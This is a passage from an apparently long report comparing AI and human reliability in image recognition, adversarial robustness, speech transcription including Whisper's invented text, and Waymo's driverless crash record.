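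Those drops are hard to interpret without human scores on the same photographs, which Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues supplied in 2020. Five people trained for the task and then labelled photographs from both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The scoring accepted any label that applied. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2, the newer set. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people overall. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals and plants, the best model was still 4 points behind people on ImageNet and 10 points behind on ImageNetV2.

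That experiment undermines the 2015 date for parity more than the problem with dog breeds does. With fairer labels and better-trained people, the models reached parity five years later, and even then it depended on their accuracy on animals and plants.

The largest gaps shrank quickly after that. In 2021, OpenAI compared CLIP with an older network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%. On ImageNet-A, the scores were 77% and 3%. As with the distortions, broader training data accounted for most of the improvement, which came about two years after these tests were published.

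### Are the last errors just bad labels?

A common reply is that the models stopped making many real errors long ago, and that the errors still counted against them come from faults in the answer key. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent researcher's review, describes an early example, a 2016 model with an error rate of 3.3%. Its developers examined the mistakes and found that only 43% were real errors. In the rest, the label was wrong, named something inconspicuous in the picture, or meant nearly the same as the model's answer.

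The most thorough check came ten years later, when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators and had them relabel all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that 0.3% were wrong. A third of the images show things from more than one category. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier", but others take an expert to spot. The annotators traced a photo of a supposed Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder.

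Correcting the bad labels did not remove most of the errors, so bad labels were not the only cause. The following scores are based on a single guess per image, so they are lower than the contest's.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Images with one undisputed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, a specialised image model | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| SigLIP2-g, which learned from images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
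| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

EVA-02 gained almost nothing because its errors moved to different images. Based on the scores Volkov and colleagues report for each group of images, about two thirds of its remaining errors fall on the 9% of scored images where the old label was wrong. It probably learned these errors from training labels with similar faults. Even on images with one undisputed category, it fails about three times in 100, a reliability of roughly one and a half nines.

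The reply is right about the benchmark, though. With 12% of its labels wrong, ImageNet cannot distinguish 90% reliability from 99%, so models kept improving long after it could no longer measure their progress.

The newer test sets also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed and measured how often the label contradicted both. The rate was 4.7% on ImageNet, using corrected labels, and 11.2% on ImageNetV2. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong, along with at least 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A. This assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer no more often on the new images than on the old ones, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its photographs were hard for models from the start. In any case, wrong labels cannot easily explain why models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2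 when Shankar's annotators did not.

GPT-5.4 had to choose one exact name out of 1,000, which is an odd task for a general-purpose model and one that most untrained people would find very hard. Its low score therefore should not suggest that it often fails to recognise a dog. But some weaknesses have lasted, and all ten models in the comparison did worse on toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-category images as a whole, by 2 points for GPT-5.4, 4 for EVA-02 and 10 for an older design. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted in 2014 that errors on abstract pictures would be hard to eliminate, and in 2021 people still did better than models on tests that included sketches and silhouettes.

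Specialised models also rely heavily on an object's surroundings. When the researchers cut each object out of its photograph, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%, while that of Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, fell only from 75% to 60%. Nobody tested people on the cut-outs, but people use context too. The annotators gave up labelling very small objects because they could identify them only from the rest of the scene. General-purpose models have other weaknesses that ImageNet doesn't measure. For example, Stanford's AI Index reported in 2026 that they still had trouble telling the time.

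### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered very slightly to make one particular model fail. The earlier tests used pictures that people took or distorted without targeting the tested model's weaknesses, though some targeted another model's. To make an adversarial example, the attacker works out which tiny change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes those changes, and repeats the process while keeping every pixel close to its original value. The result usually looks unchanged to a person.

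Accuracy under attack therefore measures the worst case within a small region around each picture. It is stricter than reliability in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for a pattern that breaks the system. It becomes relevant when there is such a search, whether by a criminal or by a training process that rewards another AI system for whatever the model approves.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks this measure. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. An ordinary network gets 95% of the original pictures right and 0% of the attacked ones. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked pictures.

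The best accuracy under attack rose from 44% for a 2018 method to 60% for one from 2019, 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Progress then seems to have stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 model first, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still treats the same set of attacks as the standard test. The leaderboard also lists defences that turned out to be worthless, including one from 2020 that scores 91% on ordinary pictures and 0% under a strong attack.

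The failure rate fell from 56% to 26% between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a tenfold reduction, or one extra nine of reliability, would take about 18 years. By contrast, models became much better at recognizing distorted and unusual photographs within two or three years.

Making a model resistant to attack also tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel by only 4 steps, the resistant models averaged 47% accuracy under attack. On unaltered pictures, they were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. A company whose customers rarely face attackers would lose accuracy every day for protection it seldom needs, which may partly explain why progress here has been slow. Resistance to small changes also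 does not make a model resistant to large ones. In the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, turning a picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%.

People also misclassify some of these pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leaderboard's top model, attacked it with 10,000 test pictures, and collected the 2,629 that fooled it. Three members of the team then classified those pictures themselves. If we assume they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, compared with the model's 74%.

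Many of the pictures that fooled the team no longer matched their labels, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid. The attack had blurred some objects beyond recognition and changed others, such as a horse, so much that most people confidently gave the same wrong answer as the model. With the invalid pictures removed, the model scored 79% and people scored 96%, with the model failing nearly six times as often.

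The study was very small, with only three researchers looking at their own data. The comparison also gives people an important advantage, because the attack targeted the network's weaknesses and nobody can compute the equivalent attack on a human brain. The result shows how often people can correctly identify pictures that a machine gets wrong, but not how well they would do under an attack designed for them.

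Larger models alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack grew with model size, data and computing power, and projected that it would level off near 90%, roughly human accuracy. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. A better method might still make it practical, and the researchers matched the previous record with 20% less computation by balancing model size and data more efficiently.

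### When did image recognition reach human level?

The answer depends on the test and on the people.

| Test | Human comparison group | When AI matched them |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | Untrained people | 2012 |
| ImageNet, five guesses | The better of two trained annotators | 2015 |
| ImageNet with fairer labels | The best of five trained people | 2020, but not on objects alone |
| Distorted pictures, seen briefly | People in a laboratory | By 2021 on 12 of 17 tests |
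| Attacked pictures | Three researchers | Not by 2024, with the same model still top in June 2026 |

By this report's definition, AI reached benchmark parity with ordinary adults in 2012, three years before the usually quoted date. Parity under natural distribution shift has no single date. AI had reached it by 2021 for most image distortions when people saw the images only briefly, but in 2020 people were still 10 points ahead at naming objects in new photographs. CLIP's results suggest that this gap then narrowed quickly, but they include no human scores, so they don't show when it closed.

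Even a firm date for that would not mark the end of a stall, because these tests are far too small to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 1,500 photographs would show only that the error rate is below 0.2%, which is somewhat short of three nines of reliability. Finding out whether a vision system fails as rarely as a person does over millions of ordinary scenes requires looking at systems in use.

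## Controlled tests of speech recognition

The claim that AI matched people at speech recognition mostly refers to one set of American telephone calls, which the US standards agency NIST compiled as a test in 2000. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number spoken.

Suppose a nurse says, "Do not give her more than two tablets at night," and a program writes, "Do give her more than two tablet at the night." It has dropped "not", replaced "tablets" with "tablet" and inserted "the". The nurse spoke ten words, so:

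word error rate = (1 substitution + 1 deletion + 1 insertion) / 10 = 30%

In the word error rate, dropping "not" from a medical transcript counts the same as inserting "the", although only the first error could harm the patient. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a program can insert any number of words that nobody spoke.

### Which people did the programs match?

Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% for telephone calls, but that figure came from a "personal communication" with no published data. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the human error rate on the NIST test calls. Microsoft already paid an outside firm to transcribe recordings every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed out each snippet, and another listened again and corrected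 the transcript.

The test has two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Microsoft's program made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both. On Switchboard the difference was about 21 words out of 21,400, which is effectively a tie.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM suspected that the human error rate was too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they had three transcribers with good records study the test's spelling conventions and then transcribe every call. A fourth transcriber checked their work.

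| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's usual firm, after checking | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's least accurate transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| The same transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's most accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's program, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's program made fewer errors than one of IBM's three transcribers before their transcripts were checked, but more than any of them afterwards. On CallHome, it made more errors than any of them even before checking. IBM picked its best transcriber by their score on the test, so that transcriber's 5.1% error rate is closer to the limit of careful human work than to what a customer would normally get.

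Much of the disagreement over CallHome probably arose because the transcribers had different amounts of context. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that IBM's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation, while Microsoft's heard separate snippets. Someone who has heard ten minutes of a family's conversation is more likely to catch an unusual nickname. The snippets matched what Microsoft's program received, which made the comparison fair, but they also removed context that people normally use.

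Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the standard training data, so programs could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's program did make more errors on the four new speakers than on the other 36 (7.5% against 5.9%), but human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same difference (7.7% against 6.0%). The four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to settle the question, but the result makes it unlikely that memorised voices explain the tie.

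*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. Choosing the stricter human score therefore delayed parity on Switchboard by only ten months. It made far more difference on CallHome, where *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) still reported an error rate of 10.0% for a program trained on the smaller of two standard collections, against 6.8% for the best transcriber.

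### How scoring rules changed the result

Some of the remaining errors came from mistakes in the reference transcripts, as with ImageNet's labels. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the Switchboard transcripts. They also changed the scoring software so that it no longer expanded every "I'm" into "I am", which could count one mistake twice, or penalised programs for leaving out "uh-huh". These changes lowered the measured error rate of IBM's best research program from the official 4.3% to 2.3%.

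They then sent the same calls to commercial transcription services. The two more accurate human services got 4.3% and 4.8% of words wrong, and two others got 12% and 13% wrong. Microsoft's commercial program got 4.5% wrong. By early 2022, a customer could get transcripts from a program about as accurate as the best human services in the comparison, for a few cents a minute instead of one to three dollars.

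IBM's program had an advantage because its developers gave it the start and end times of each utterance. But the other programs did at most 1.3 points worse without those times, and a drop that size would still leave IBM's program ahead of every human service. The linguist could consult the human transcripts while correcting the key, which if anything favoured people.

Equal error rates can hide different kinds of error. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the transcripts behind Microsoft's 2016 claim and found that people's errors were mostly omissions, while the program more often wrote the wrong word. On CallHome, people missed over 13% of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "well". The program caught most of those, but it was 80% more likely than people to mishear a content word, such as a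 noun or a verb, and about three times as likely to insert one. The human transcript would have been more useful to someone reading it to find out what happened.

### Where parity did not carry over

The Microsoft paper's title changed from "Achieving" to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* when it was published in a journal, and its abstract limited the claim to programs with "sufficient matched training data". IBM's results show why that condition mattered. IBM trained its program on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, almost all of it calls between strangers, with only 15 hours from CallHome. The best transcriber's error rate was 1.7 points higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the program's was 4.8 points higher.

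Two years after the tie on Switchboard, people still made about half as many errors as IBM's program on television and radio news, even though presenters mostly read the news out clearly. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) reported error rates of 6.5% and 5.9% for the program on two news tests, and 3.6% and 2.8% for people.

**Dialect.** In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested several leading programs on interviews with Black and white Americans. Mansfield and colleagues report that the average error rate was more than 80% higher for the Black speakers. At that ratio, a program that got 10 words in 100 wrong for a white speaker would get more than 18 wrong for a Black speaker. This doesn't show how far the programs were behind human listeners, who may also struggle with an unfamiliar dialect. Work on foreign accents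 also leaves the comparison with humans unclear. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites a human benchmark of 5.8%, which comes from the telephone tests, but notes that accented speech may be harder for human transcribers too.

**Several people talking.** Microsoft's 2016 program was designed for calls with one speaker at each end. In two CallHome calls, a second person also spoke at one end, and Stolcke and Droppo found that the program got 37.5% and 64.7% of the second speakers' words wrong, compared with an average of about 12% for everyone else. Human and machine errors tended to rise and fall together for the other speakers, but not for these two. Such calls were too few to affect the overall score much.

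**Distant microphones.** Research contests such as the CHiME challenges have long tested programs on speech recorded from across a noisy room. In June 2026, the acoustics company Treble Technologies (2026) announced a public leaderboard for the same problem, covering echo, background noise and competing speech in simulated rooms. Such a leaderboard can rank programs, but determining when they matched human performance also requires testing people in the same conditions.

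DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a program trained on the largest collection of transcribed English child speech assembled for open models. It makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives, but its error rate is still 31% for children aged 3 and 4, compared with 11% at ages 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11, and 5% from age 12. Adults often have trouble understanding a three-year-old they don't know, so part of that 31% may come from speech that no listener could understand.

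**Impaired speech.** The choice of listener matters most here. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested a program adapted to one Czech speaker whose speech is very hard to understand. Eight strangers transcribed 25 recordings with a character error rate of 118%, worse than the 100% a blank transcript would score, so "typical human level" is a nearly meaningless standard for this speaker. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best of them, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the program, but already knew much of what the speaker was likely to say.

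**Names and codes.** People get names wrong too. IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" for "Bentsy" ten times. But wrong names and numbers are especially troublesome when software acts on the transcript. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 items such as phone numbers and file paths. Although two well-known programs both had word error rates near 10%, one preserved 87% of the items and the other 79%.

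### What larger and more varied training data changed

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). That is about 340 times as much as IBM used in 2017. As with image recognition, broader training data reduced distribution shift, in this case because it included many more voices, microphones and kinds of background noise.

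In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) tested people and several generations of speech recognition programs on the same noisy recordings. They added noise to 30 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The noise ranged from nearly twice the power of the speech to a tenth of it. Twenty people each transcribed a few recordings, which they could pause and replay. The scores below are word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

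| Listener | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet, an older program | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2, an older program | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Parakeet, trained on 120,000 hours of speech | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |

The older programs were about level with people on clean recordings and far behind in noise, which is the pattern people usually mean by a stall. In noise, Parakeet and Whisper made well under half as many errors as people. The programs differ in design as well as training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Size probably contributed too, since a much smaller version of Whisper scored 85.4% in noise, about the same as people.

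The experiment was small, with only 60 human transcripts of noisy recordings. The participants were not professional transcribers working to a standard, and they could mark speech as incomprehensible instead of guessing. These marks earned no credit in the scoring, but they show a reader of the transcript that something is missing. Still, the lead of about nine points is hard to explain by scoring rules alone, and ordinary listeners are the right comparison group for typical human performance.

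Distribution shift still lowered Parakeet's accuracy. When de Oliveira and colleagues first ran the noisy recordings through noise-removal software, its accuracy fell from 95% to between 73% and 90%, depending on the software. They think this is probably because the large training collections contain noisy speech but little speech that software has cleaned up. People also found the cleaned-up recordings harder, and Parakeet still outperformed them.

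*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition programs, with results as of March 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average error rate on short English clips, 5.4%, against 7.4% for Whisper Large v3. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, such as interviews and company earnings calls, the best program, from ElevenLabs, got 7.3% of words wrong, and Cohere's got 9.7%. *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., September 2026) reported that a new Chinese program had an error rate of 1.7% on a different index, down from 4.7% for the previous version, an improvement of nearly half a nine in one release.

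These averages cannot be compared directly with the human scores from Switchboard because the recordings are different. Developers may also tune programs to public tests. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that scores suggesting human-level performance may partly reflect patterns learned from the tests. To counter this, Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard, announced 11 secret sets of recordings in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), with separate averages for American and other accents and for scripted and spontaneous speech. It added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November (Bezzam, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026).

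### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper also sometimes writes fluent sentences that are nowhere in the recording, a failure that earlier tests had not looked for. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or falsely implied that someone had authority. This is roughly one harmful invention in 260 clips. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

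Silence and noise trigger the same behaviour. Word error rate is undefined for these clips because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40% of clips without speech, often stock phrases typical of subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87% on another set of such clips. The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds chosen, but a person given a recording of an empty room would almost never write anything.

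Whisper can also get stuck repeating itself. In the worst case that de Oliveira and colleagues saw, it wrote so many extra words that its error rate was 2,161%. For this part of the work they used their larger set, which had 676 recordings, so one such transcript would add 3.2 percentage points to the average error rate. To keep these cases from dominating their comparison with people, they counted any accuracy below zero as zero. This is sensible for comparing typical performance, but it removes most of the penalty for the failures that matter most for reliability.

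The defect can spread to other programs because developers have trained some of them on Whisper's transcripts. Newer programs from other companies also invent text. On a set of noise-only clips, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25% of the clips, and Funasr-ASR for 29%.

These inventions have a lot in common, which makes them easier to reduce than a long tail of unrelated errors. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most common invented phrases into a list for software to filter out. Aparin and colleagues found signs of an invention in Whisper's internal activity and adjusted that activity to cut the rate on their clips from 87% to 27%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of more than 80%, and the method in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, which trains a program to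 detect its own uncertainty, lowered the rate on noise to 4.5%. These are big improvements from single changes, but a system that invents speech in one of every 22 noise-only clips still does far worse than a person would.

### Has the stall ended?

Speech recognition programs have matched or surpassed humans in average error on one adult speaking fairly standard English. They matched careful transcribers on calls between strangers in 2017, and in the 2026 experiment they made far fewer errors than ordinary listeners on read sentences, both in quiet and in noise. For very impaired speech, a listener who knows the speaker well can still make fewer errors than a program built for that speaker. The programs' error rates are higher for small children, strong dialects, distant microphones and people talking over each other, but without human scores on the same recordings, nobody can tell how much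 of the difficulty is specific to machines.

If reliability includes avoiding rare severe errors, the stall continues even for speakers who are easy to transcribe, about nine years after programs reached parity with humans on Switchboard. Human transcribers also insert words, but Mansfield and colleagues found that these were mostly small words such as "a" and "the", which make a sentence more grammatical. A program that adds a false threat to a witness's testimony, or a false symptom to a medical consultation, makes a more serious error because it changes the meaning.

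Even a rare error can become likely over a long recording. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of inventing a phrase in each half-minute of a one-hour court hearing, independently of the other half-minutes. The transcript then has a 70% chance of containing at least one invented phrase, and a 37% chance of containing a harmful one if 38% of invented phrases are harmful. The 1% figure comes from an older program and from speakers with unusually long pauses, so a current program should do better on an ordinary hearing. But the rate per half-minute would have to fall to about one in 12,000 to bring the chance of any invented phrase in the hour below 1%.

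*Calm-Whisper* notes that reviewers can recognise and remove most invented text, but they need the recording to do so reliably, because invented sentences can be as fluent and plausible as real ones. In IBM's experiment, transcribing a recording took 12 to 14 times its length, and checking the transcript took about twice its length. If checking a program's transcript takes no longer than that, a court or hospital that uses a program for the first transcription and keeps the human check still saves about seven eighths of the work. But IBM's checker removed less than a tenth of the remaining errors on Switchboard, so such a check cannot be trusted to catch a wrong dose or a missing "not".

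Programs already transcribe clear recordings of adults with an average error as low as that of paid transcribers, so rare severe errors are probably what stops courts and hospitals from using these transcripts without a human check. For a clinic that treats small children or people with impaired speech, average error is still the more immediate obstacle. Errors in drug names and doses are severe, and they are not rare if programs get these details wrong as often as they do the phone numbers and file paths in Voice Code Bench.

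## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Driving has no standard test with a human score, unlike image and speech recognition, where such scores let people debate when programs matched humans. For most of the field's history, developers measured how far a car could go without help. Nobody gave human drivers this test because nearly all would have passed. The claim that AI reached typical human scores early is therefore weakest for driving, even though driving is the most familiar example of a long tail.

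### Long drives and good demonstrations

In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98.2% of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In the same year, a car that Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues had built in Munich drove to Denmark, controlling both its steering and its speed. It once went 158 km without human intervention, but on average it needed help every 9 km. These cars could keep to a lane on a clear road about as well as a person, but a driver who needs help every few minutes is far below typical human level.

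Google started its driverless car project in 2009. Its engineers first aimed to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without anyone touching the controls, and they did so within two years. But a team can retry a route until the car succeeds, so this result showed that the car could complete the routes, but it didn't show how often the car failed.

Google's cars drove 424,331 miles with test drivers aboard between September 2014 and November 2015, according to the company's first report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons, and when engineers replayed those moments in a simulator, the car hit something in 13 of them. This record is better evidence of how well the cars drove than the demonstrations, which by about 2014 were smooth enough to convince experts such as Karpathy that the technology was nearly ready.

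The 13 collisions work out to one in about 33,000 miles. American vehicles have 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one in about 300,000 miles, according to Waymo, the company that Google's project became. Some of the 13 collisions would have been too minor to report, but even if only a third were serious enough to be reported, the car would have crashed three times as often as people do. So without their test drivers, the cars that gave such impressive rides were probably well below typical human level.

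### Miles between disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over or the car hands back control. California published each company's disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by the average distance driven between disengagements.

The ranking was a poor measure of reliability. Baidu, a Chinese company that also tested in California, reported about 200 miles per disengagement in 2018 and 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo's 13,219. That would be a gain of almost two nines of reliability in one year, but the 2019 figure came from only six disengagements, and companies differed in which disengagements they thought they had to report.

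Waymo's average distance between disengagements, when the test driver takes over from the software, fell from about 30,000 miles in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, when the company did more of its testing in San Francisco. Busy streets and cautious test drivers lower the figure, while repeating easy routes raises it. The measure also has no human equivalent, because only learners drive with a supervisor ready to take over.

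### The first service without drivers

Once a company removes the test driver, it has to count crashes instead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dates Waymo's public service in Phoenix to 2020. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles there that year with nobody at the wheel. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles.

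Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, puts the 2026 figure at more than 500,000. In the second quarter of 2026, the cars in Waymo's safety analysis covered about 50 million miles, roughly as many as they covered from 2021 through 2024.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

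To compare crash rates, researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven, both for driverless cars and for people driving on similar roads. The comparison is difficult because companies have to report very minor bumps, while people often report nothing. The US road safety agency estimates that people fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.

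Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and test cars from several companies. They judged that in 78% of the crashes, a reasonable person would not have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which was 4.06 per million miles.

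These were judgement calls, but they fit the other evidence fairly well. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they considered too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues also cite a 2017 study that found Google's cars, with test drivers aboard, had a 64% lower crash rate than human drivers. A later study was the first of these to compare driverless cars with human drivers, and it found a 55% lower rate over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The studies used different methods, so the three crash-rate reductions do not form a trend, but they suggest that Waymo used much of its technical progress to expand into harder areas while staying about as safe relative to human drivers.

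Waymo's own, much larger analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. It finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 180 instead of about 1,020. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. In nines, the advantage is about three quarters of a nine for all injury crashes and 1.3 nines for serious ones.

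| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The analysis gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

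Human crash rates vary far more between cities than Waymo's do, so the percentages depend heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries, which raises the human rate by nearly half, and gives extra weight to dense districts where people crash more. Teoh and colleagues make no such adjustment and average over the whole urban area. By their estimates, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. In Austin they had 3% more, based on two crashes.

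Without the allowance for unreported injuries, Waymo's overall advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Compared with the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five, Waymo's average rate would still be about 66% lower. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but only a very large error in the human figures would remove it.

Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82% lower. The newness of Waymo's cars does not explain much of the difference either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent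 models.

Waymo's analysis also excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records also omit vehicles that were not touched. If a robotaxi stops somewhere odd and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which examined 78 of the more serious crashes, describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

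There are no good figures comparing Waymo's cars with careful or professional drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The campaign group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York City's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Waymo considers the public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers too poor for a comparison.

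### Can the mileage settle deaths?

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical test. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles needed to show that a fleet matches the national death rate, but that rate includes driving on freeways and rural roads.

For a closer comparison, Teoh and colleagues report that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in four areas. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over its 271 million miles. If the true number is zero or one, luck is an unlikely explanation, because cars no safer than human drivers would do that well less than 2% of the time. If it is three, they would do that well 15% of the time.

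Any conclusion about deaths therefore depends on one or two crashes, which may have little to do with how the car drives. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Dallas is outside the five areas, but a similar death inside them would count against Waymo because its analysis ignores fault.

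### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car asks a remote assistant for help, the assistant may choose a lane or draw a path for it. Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the combined performance of its cars and human assistants. Waymo says this help has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason the company could expand safely.

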